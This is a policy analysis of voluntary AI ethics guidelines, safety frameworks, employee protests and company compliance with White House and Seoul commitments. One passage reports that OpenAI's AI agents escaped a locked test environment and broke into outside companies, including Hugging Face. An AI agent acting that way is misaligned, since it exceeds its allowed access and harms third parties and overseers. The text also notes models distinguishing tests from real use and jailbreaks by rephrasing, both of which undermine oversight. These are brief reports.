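# Voluntary ethics guidelines and political action as ways to manage AI risk

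## What are voluntary AI guidelines, and what are the alternatives?

Voluntary AI guidelines are principles, codes and promises about artificial intelligence (AI) that no law requires anyone to follow. Governments, companies, professional societies and campaign groups have written hundreds of them, most since 2017. Some are one-page lists of values such as fairness and privacy. Others are long company documents on the tests a new model must pass before release.

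Lawyers class all of these as soft law. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define a soft-law programme as one that creates substantial expectations that a government cannot directly enforce. Hard law "takes the form of legislation or regulation", according to The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022). Treaties between states are also hard law. Many government ministries publish soft law. Ignoring soft law can still have consequences. According to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, the top journals in stem cell research take papers only from scientists who can show that they follow the field's agreed standards. No government enforces those standards, but researchers who ignore them cannot publish in those journals.

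Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because the definition has to change as the technology advances, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (up to and including loss of control over a system) and systemic effects such as job losses. The World Internet Conference finds that crime, false information and threats to critical systems already do real harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming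 tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

### Four kinds of guideline

A statement of principle declares values and leaves the reader to apply them. The best-known early example is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that more than 5,700 people have signed. Principle 5 reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 10 calls for alignment with human values, which is more ambitious than alignment in the technical sense of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Principle 2 leaves the question of which values to future research. Signatories face no consequences for cutting corners, and it would be hard to say what counts as doing so.

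Professional codes address the people who do the work. For example, the German Society of Informatics has ethical guidelines for its field, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists the 2018 version as a voluntary commitment.

Companies also make promises to governments. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which six US companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is only President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) reported that the Accord sets no consequences for breaches. Because a promise like this has named parties and a date, journalists can at least ask later whether the companies kept it.

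Safety frameworks are the most specific of the four. In a safety framework, a company states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, the company requires security controls and safeguards. If it reaches "Critical", the company halts further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues call such frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use. They also note that companies typically set no numerical limits on risk like those in aviation or nuclear power, and that harms such as unlawful surveillance get less attention.

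Specific commitments matter because people can tell when a company breaks them. A company that kept developing a model past its own "Critical" threshold without the promised safeguards would plainly have broken its commitment, whereas nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise to benefit humanity.

### How many there are

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena made the first careful count of AI ethics guidelines in their 2019 review, *Artificial Intelligence*. They found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own.

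Eleven principles recurred across the 84 texts, but none appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity appeared in only six. There was less agreement on the top five than these counts suggest, because the same word covered different demands. Under "transparency", some texts called on companies to disclose source code, others the limits of a system, and others their investments in AI. The proposed remedies followed the writers' interests. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

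Gutierrez and Marchant's broader database at Arizona State University holds 634 soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of which they date to 2017 or later. Governments and other public bodies created more than a third, so soft law is not just something companies invented to protect themselves. A companion article, *Soft law 2.0*, breaks the total down by type: 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles, 60 standards and only 23 professional codes. The rest are partnerships, certification schemes and voluntary bans.

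The 84 and 634 totals differ mostly because the two counts use different criteria for what to include. A third count, by AlgorithmWatch, lists 167 guidelines and marks eight of them as binding. Any exact total is therefore somewhat doubtful, but both counts that include dates show a surge after 2016. Those two counts stop in 2019, before the first safety frameworks and before the promises that frontier developers made to governments.

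Only about 30% of the programmes in the database publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, though some of the others may have one that they keep private. This share is a better guide to the programmes' likely effect than the totals are. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that organisations will certainly abandon a programme if they do not find its enforcement in their interest.

After 2019 the centre of activity moved from general ethics towards promises by the firms that build frontier models:

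- January 2017: researchers and AI leaders meet at Asilomar, in a gathering that CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre, describes as the sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.
- 2018: Google and OpenAI publish principles of their own.
- 2019: the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopts its recommendation on AI.
- July and September 2023: leading companies give safety commitments to the Biden White House.
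- May 2024: developers at a summit in Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks.
- 2025: twelve companies publish or update such frameworks.
- September 2026: six companies sign the Accord.
- 3 December 2026: the signatories agree on first deadlines, including an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

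### The other routes

Voluntary guidelines are one of four ways to manage AI risk. The others are political action, meaning national laws and international treaties; technical safety research; and institutions that can check a developer or impose financial costs on it, such as auditors, insurers, courts and company boards. Each depends on something different, so they fail for different reasons.

Voluntary guidelines are attractive because they are quick to introduce. Any organisation can write one, amend it the following year and apply it across borders while a legislature is still debating definitions. Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that such measures are inherently imperfect but expects them to fill the governance gap in the short term because nothing else can. Organisations need a reason to comply, and *Soft law 2.0* lists several: the wish to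 avoid stricter law, access to something valuable such as insurance cover or a research grant, and reputation. Guidelines also need people to carry them out and check compliance. This requires a budget, trained staff and a committee with some standing inside the company, and a third party outside it to verify the results. RAND Europe, in research for Microsoft, found that voluntary schemes divide roughly into labels and certificates with criteria that an auditor can apply, and codes that state how organisations ought to behave.

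Political action can compel those who would never volunteer. This requires a majority willing to pass a law and an agency with enough expertise and access to notice violations. Many governments lack such an agency even where they have the majority. The World Internet Conference examined the readiness of 24 countries and found that most did relatively well on institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. With treaties, each state must also be able to check that the others comply.

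Lawmakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The European Union, South Korea and California have all imposed some legal duties on AI developers, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how those duties had affected companies' practices or actual risk.

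Technical research aims to make AI systems themselves safer through alignment training, filters that block dangerous requests, and methods for inspecting what happens inside a model. These techniques work only partly. Users can still sometimes get harmful material by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Even a perfect technique would need a developer willing to adopt it, and some may be reluctant because content filters take extra computing power and stronger safeguards can make a product less useful.

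Auditors, insurers, courts and boards can back up a company's promise by providing an outsider or a superior who can object. They need information from inside the company and the power to impose consequences for what they find. That information is scarce for safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether companies comply with their own frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

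In practice people combine these routes, and the combinations may be more promising than any single route. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks, so a document that companies began writing voluntarily now comes with legal duties. Conversely, the Accord's signatories have volunteered to bring in an external auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The routes can also interfere with each other. Angela Daly, a law scholar at Strathclyde University, told Tech Monitor that industry sometimes uses ethics to look active and so avoid regulation.

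### What it means for a guideline to work

A guideline has shaped AI development only if developers behaved differently than they would have without it, and nobody can observe what they would have done. Keeping a promise is not enough to show this, because a developer might have done the same thing anyway. For example, the Accord's signatories have promised to maintain internal teams that watch over their safety controls, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. Those companies could comply fully with that clause without changing anything they do.

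Effects can also be judged by how deep they go, on four levels: published words, internal procedures, decisions that require a sacrifice, and harm avoided. A release decision can illustrate these levels. On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord, OpenAI cancelled the release of one of its models over safety concerns, according to a BBC report relayed by MercoPress.

OpenAI had already published its Preparedness Framework, which describes the capabilities it regards as dangerous. Publishing a framework is easy, and a company can do it while neglecting the internal procedures needed to apply it to a particular model. Staff have to run the tests, record the results and take them to somebody with the authority to stop a launch. When OpenAI cancelled the release, it gave up whatever revenue and advantage over its rivals the model would have brought. Nobody knows whether the cancellation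 avoided any harm. The model might have caused a serious incident or none, and a competitor could still release something just as risky.

Evidence gets scarcer at each level. Researchers have counted documents several times, but they can mostly see procedures only where companies choose to describe them. RAND Europe urged tracking the outcomes of voluntary schemes over time, yet Bengio and colleagues still list how far companies meet their commitments as a gap in the evidence.

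Although OpenAI sacrificed a launch by pulling the model, we can't tell whether a guideline caused the decision. The company might have done the same without any safety framework, for fear of lawsuits or bad press. The case does show that a leading developer will sometimes give up a launch and cite safety as the reason. To credit a guideline, we would want to see the test result, the threshold the model crossed, and some evidence that the decision-makers would have gone ahead without a written threshold.

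## Do ethical principles change what developers decide?

Written principles seem to change little by themselves. Research on company codes suggests that these codes work mainly where managers enforce them, and an experiment detected no effect on software developers' choices from showing them a professional code. Employees who act together have sometimes achieved more. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after its staff protested, and published its AI principles only afterwards.

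### Why medicine is a poor model

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) notes that many AI guidelines have converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. He argues that these principles guide doctors because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacks comparable institutions in four respects.

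The most basic difference between medicine and AI development is that a doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better. The doctor also has a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. For example, a firm that makes software for criminal sentencing sells it to courts and owes its main duty to shareholders, but the software's errors harm defendants. These groups want different things, so they compete over how ethical questions are settled.

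Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it ever since. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines with no such shared history, and they may never learn how their design choices affected people.

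Developers also need methods for turning principles into decisions. Doctors usually follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have worked out over decades, rather than reasoning directly from "avoid harm". Techniques for building values into software exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, without the pressure to ship a product.

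Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, whereas a programmer who breaks a professional society's code of ethics may be expelled from the society but can keep programming.

The legal difference between medicine and AI development has narrowed since 2019, because some governments now impose duties on AI developers. But those duties fall mostly on companies and don't give engineers anything like a doctor's personal duty to a patient. Mittelstadt also concedes that medical standards have not entirely prevented negligence. His comparison therefore shows that principles need support, but not how much they help once they have it.

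### What 22 guidelines left out

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared the issues covered in 22 major guidelines. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18, accountability in 17, and transparency and safety in 16. Only three covered whistleblower protection, and two covered the hidden harms of AI, such as energy use and badly paid data labelling. The guidelines most often covered issues for which engineers had technical fixes or could expect to develop them.

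Even so, only two of the 22 documents contained any technical explanation. A guideline from the IEEE, an engineering association, had none in more than 108,000 words. Neither it nor Microsoft's 75-word guideline gave engineers many instructions.

Hagendorff asks whether ethics guidelines affect decisions in AI and answers, "No, most often not." His reasons are largely theoretical. He argues that companies reward speed and profit, and that developers with deadlines find it easiest to skip ethical questions. This is plausible, but he compared the texts of guidelines, which can't establish what their readers did.

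In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He considers them meaningless because a company can define a word such as "justice" or "sustainability" to fit a product it has already planned. The oil and gas industry, for instance, promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability.

### "Avoid harm" applied to a release decision

Avoiding harm is one of the most common principles in AI guidelines. Suppose a company has to decide whether to publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, alter it and train away its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies.

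One director wants to publish a model's weights, believing that secrecy causes harm. If the weights were public, outside researchers could find faults that the company missed, hospitals could use the model without sending patient records to another firm, and no single company would control access. A second director wants to withhold the weights because criminals could use an altered copy for cyberattacks or for help with a biological weapon. Both are sincerely applying the principle "avoid harm", but it cannot settle their dispute because it doesn't specify whose harm counts, how likely the harm must be, or whether withholding a benefit is a harm.

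Real companies have this disagreement too. Willison (2026) describes an open letter that defended open weights as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but the company also said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

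The directors would have less to argue about under a rule like this one, which is invented for illustration:

> Before publishing any weights, the company gives an outside laboratory a copy of the model with its refusals removed. The laboratory asks 200 volunteers without biological training to do a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Half use the model and half use a search engine. If the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more, the company keeps the weights private.

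If 12 of the 100 volunteers with a search engine succeed and 25 of the 100 with the model do, the difference is 13 percentage points, so the company keeps the weights private whichever director has more influence. If 17 succeed with the model, the difference is 5 points and the company may publish the weights. Anyone who sees the results can check whether the company followed the rule.

The rule has problems too. With groups of this size, chance alone makes the measured difference uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, so a result of 5 points is weak reassurance. The test also doesn't cover cyberattacks, and no experiment can prove that the threshold should be 10 points rather than 5. Somebody has to decide how much risk the benefits of publication justify, and the principle "avoid harm" at least gives them a reason to ask.

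### Which criticisms survive

Philosophers who defend guidelines accept that principles alone give too little guidance, but they point out that some guidelines are more detailed. One set lists more than 70 requirements under its principles, including a duty to balance a system's performance against how well people can explain its decisions. The right balance depends on the use, since accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanation may matter more in policing.

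They also argue that a vague word can be useful when no single definition fits every case. Suppose a bank labels some loan applicants "high risk", and 20% of applicants in one group would default, compared with 40% in another. Unless the label is always right, the bank can't make it equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of error (rejecting people who would repay and accepting people who won't) equally common in both. The word "fairness" describes the shared concern, and a more specific requirement can make the bank choose one measure and publish its choice.

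This is a good defense of detailed guidelines, but not of short lists of values. Even detailed guidelines leave much to the developer's judgment. Either director in the weights example could comply with a duty to "balance" harms by writing down the trade-off they already preferred.

Munn's recommendations suggest that he objects more to principles being abstract than to their being voluntary. He favours datasheets, which record where training data came from, and model cards, which report how well a model performs for different groups of people. Companies can adopt both without a law requiring them, though he also wants lawsuits and fines to enforce accountability. He claims that work on principles diverts immense resources from better projects, but he doesn't estimate the amount.

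The charge that principles are "isolated" is about the industry around them. Munn describes workplaces with a record of sexism and racism, and degree courses that cover ethics only in the last few sessions, if time allows. Some guidelines require an ethical company culture, but this is a weak response because a company with a bad culture can ignore that requirement as easily as the rest.

A stronger defence is that principles can change a culture over time. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and many now see getting the patient's informed consent as part of being a good doctor. Doctors who believe in it make sure that the patient understands the treatment, where others may just collect a signature. Shared values can make a formal rule work better and guide people when no rule applies.

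The history of medical ethics supports this only in part. In the United States, the Belmont Report's principles were part of the same reform as a new law, the National Research Act of 1974, so we can't tell from that case what the principles would have done alone.

The defenders largely concede that guidelines are "toothless" and look for enforcement elsewhere. They cite the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet European standards. But European law backs that mark, and manufacturers who misuse it risk penalties. Munn gives an example more typical of AI. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its principles, but gave the council no power to veto projects. The criticism that guidelines are toothless still holds, as does the criticism that they are vague when a guideline is only a list of values.

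### Showing developers a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, publishes a code of ethics that it intends as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether the code influenced the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

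Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. They told the control group only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short vignettes, each describing a dilemma, and chose between two actions in each or answered "unsure". In one, a developer could either copy work onto a personal drive to continue at home or stay late at the office.

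The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for either the students or the professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software lowered a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

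These results are evidence against the idea that a code changes people's decisions as soon as they read it. They are weaker evidence about codes in general, partly because of the sample size. The table gives the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, using a standard approximation for a single comparison. The last column converts this effect into a shift in answers on a vignette where opinion is evenly split.

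| Participants | Saw the code | Control group | Smallest detectable effect | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 34 | 0.71 standard deviations | 35 percentage points |
| Professionals | 49 | 56 | 0.55 standard deviations | 27 percentage points |
| Both together | 78 | 90 | 0.43 standard deviations | 22 percentage points |

McNamara and colleagues analysed students and professionals separately, so the first two rows apply. They would probably not have detected the effect of a code that changed the minds of one professional in ten. Because they corrected for running many tests, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were even larger than those rows show.

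On one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who had the code of ethics chose the same option, against 50% of those without it. A gap that large would usually count as significant if it were the only one tested, but chance should produce about one such gap in 22 comparisons, so correcting for multiple comparisons was reasonable. The gap may be noise or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

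The control group had also heard that their new employer valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to that message, rather than the difference between a company that cares about ethics and one that doesn't. Participants saw the code once, knew that no manager would reward or punish them, and reported what they would do in an imagined job. Months of training in a real company might have a larger effect, but a small effect might disappear under a real deadline.

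Later writers have overstated this study's findings. Hagendorff takes it to show that ethics codes have almost no effect, and Munn takes it to show that developers did not change their established ways of working. But the researchers did not observe anyone at work. They found no evidence of an effect and acknowledged that one might appear in a larger sample.

The researchers' most suggestive finding was unplanned. Of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, none would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so students who follow such news may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the history of medical ethics, where disasters prompted the major codes.

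### What company codes do in other industries

Results from experiments outside computing are less bleak. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Within computing, an earlier study found that codes did little to prevent employees from misusing their employers' systems, and that whether employees denied responsibility for their actions mattered more.

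Reviewers have struggled to combine such results. Kaptein and Schwartz's 2008 review, *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found that existing studies conflicted, which they attributed to differing definitions, poor data and methods, and a lack of theory. For example, one researcher might ask whether a code exists and another whether employees know what is in it. Both could report on "the effect of codes" and disagree without either being wrong. A tally of positive and negative studies would hide the difference in what they measured.

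Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, separately measured whether a company had a code of ethics, what the code contained, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how firmly senior and local managers built it into daily work. Together these factors explained 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. The existence of a code alone explained very little, and under some conditions a code was counterproductive.

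Mittelstadt reports a similar conclusion from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It found that having a code made no discernible difference unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture.

These findings suggest that the ACM experiment tested the weakest version of a code, a text without managers' backing. However, companies that enforce their codes may also hire more carefully or treat staff better, and it is hard to separate the effects of these practices from those of enforcement using surveys. Most of this research also concerns ordinary misconduct such as fraud, while the harder cases in AI are often decisions that the company itself wants to make.

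### Who has the power to act

Even a developer who knows and agrees with an ethics code may have no say. Munn cites interviews that Vakkuri and colleagues conducted at five companies involved in AI development. All the participants called ethics important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that persuading developers that ethics matters isn't the main difficulty.

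Volkswagen's software engineers objected to management about the cheating software, according to McNamara and colleagues, but did not take their concerns to the authorities. They had recognised the problem, but the decision belonged to their managers. The company has since paid some $30 billion in compensation.

Hagendorff makes the same point about AI, finding that organisations rarely empower engineers to raise ethical concerns. Mittelstadt warns that employees who put the public before the company often suffer serious personal consequences, and he wants ethics to address organisations and business models as well as individuals. Guidelines have helped little here, since only three of the 22 Hagendorff compared covered whistleblowers.

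### When employees act together

Collective protest gives employees influence they lack alone. A company can replace one engineer who refuses a task, but replacing hundreds is expensive, especially when rivals want to hire them.

The best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from the project and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. Some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its AI principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It also said it would continue other work with the military.

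Staff therefore won most of their first demand and part of their second. The protest led to the principles, so the principles cannot have caused Google to leave Maven. They did turn that single decision into a general pledge, which Google removed in 2025.

Ethics may not have been Google's only motive. Hagendorff treats the withdrawal as a departure from purely economic behaviour, but adds that companies also fear damage to their reputations. Which motive prevailed may not matter much for changing a decision, but it does affect how long the change lasts, since a company that acts to protect its reputation can reconsider when public attention moves on.

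Once a limit exists, employees can organise to defend it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A written restriction gives staff at different companies a specific position to defend together, an effect that an experiment on individuals reading a code alone would miss.

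The largest recent appeal was addressed to the US government instead. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They feared that if AI systems soon automate AI research, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

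The statement had 1,171 signatures in its early days, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI down if that became necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented the request more broadly, as a demand to slow AI down.

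They had different reasons for wanting it. The Decoder quotes OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam as unsure what form the tools should take and wary of excessive governance. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

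Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These executives can already change much of what their own companies do. By their own account, they signed because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

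The first responses were friendly, but none committed a company to delaying a model. Anthropic told Gold that it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that frontier AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

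OpenAI had just paused some training for another reason. A week before the statement appeared, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the pause.

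Two months later, six companies signed the Accord, promising an external auditor and board oversight. These measures fall short of the international pacing tools that the employees requested, and the timing alone doesn't show that the employees' statement influenced the companies.

The Google protesters asked their employer to drop a specific contract, and anyone could see whether it did. The 2026 signatories asked a government to support an effort, but they set no deadline, and no particular decision would count as a refusal. Their aim was also much larger than one company could grant, which makes it harder for employees to use the threat of leaving.

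## Do AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

There is public evidence that AI companies have done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. They do best on promises that also help to sell their products, such as describing what a model can do, and worst on protecting their models from theft. Most of the companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework have done so, but the wording often leaves them so much discretion that outsiders could hardly tell if a company broke its own framework.

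### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the White House text. The researchers, based at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, gave a company a point if its own public documents showed by 31 December 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

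OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). It missed points on having a programme to detect insider threats (such as employees who might steal a model), reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%, or 52% according to the abstract by Wang and colleagues that the conference published.

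The averages don't show the large differences between the parts of each commitment. The last two columns give how many of the 16 companies earned the point.

| Commitment | Average score | Part that most companies met | Part that fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Tools to detect the company's own content (15) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations (5) |
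| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Sharing information | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% | Using outside testers (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
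| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Adding AI to an existing reward scheme (7) | Setting up new rewards or contests (4) |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Cybersecurity practices (4) | Detecting insider threats (1) |

The paper gives two averages for model weights, 17% and 23%. In the 17% figure, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, Google and Amazon earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48. The 23% figure also counts three points that the researchers gave Palantir by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models.

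Default points also inflate the 92% score for marking content, since companies that make no audio or images received full points. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed scores were for things it doesn't make. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites marking content as the promise companies have honoured best. That ranking holds without the default points, because the eight companies that do make audio or images still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

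### What a point proves

A company could miss points without breaking a promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. It could, for example, guard its model weights well but score zero for not disclosing how. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of a security system would weaken it. Salesforce had publicly described 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because the researchers found no evidence that these covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

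The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step without subtracting for conduct that worked against the promise. They could hardly have done otherwise with a promise as vague as "protecting children", but as a result, a high score is weak evidence of how well a company does something.

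The scores also don't show that the promises caused the behaviour. Salesforce got its point on protecting children for its role in a task force, documented in 2019, four years before the company signed the White House commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but any company with a product to sell would want to do that anyway.

The same problem affects the finding that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74% while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The association may have helped its members comply, but they are also large developers with more to document, and membership itself could earn a company up to two of the 30 points.

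The scoring also involved a good deal of judgment. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half. The whole team then discussed the disagreements, which made the final scores more reliable, but a difference of one or two points between companies still means little.

The researchers make three recommendations to governments that seek voluntary promises from AI companies. Each promise should precisely define its goal and the evidence needed to show that the company met it. Promises should also fit the company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that trains no models to guard model weights. Finally, the public should be able to verify the results. For instance, each company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did and what it changed.

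The last of these matters most, because companies judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its commitment to share information. The researchers disagreed, because they read "sharing" as telling other companies or governments things that were not already public. Precise wording would have prevented that dispute, but the study has no evidence on whether it would have made Meta share more.

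### The Seoul promise and its deadline

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) contains a promise that is easier to check. Each company that signed the commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

The companies also agreed that each framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do on reaching one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

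Sixteen companies signed at first, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the eventual total at 20. By late 2025, 12 had frameworks that reviewers could examine: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That leaves eight signatories, though some may have published something the reviewers did not count as a framework.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months and published one in August 2025, about three months late. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The institute also told the French company Mistral to publish a full framework. Both had signed in Seoul.

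Even so, the Seoul promise is the best evidence that a voluntary guideline changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened, so the promise can't explain those. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025, and several companies published theirs in the days just before the French summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. However, the deadline led companies to publish documents, which is the easiest kind of change for a guideline to bring about.

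### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored each of the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

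These scores are low partly because the standard is high. SaferAI's own researchers created the benchmark, and the companies never promised to manage risk the way a nuclear plant does, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. A fairer test compares a company with what other AI companies have already written down. A company that copied its peers' best-scoring practice on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median.

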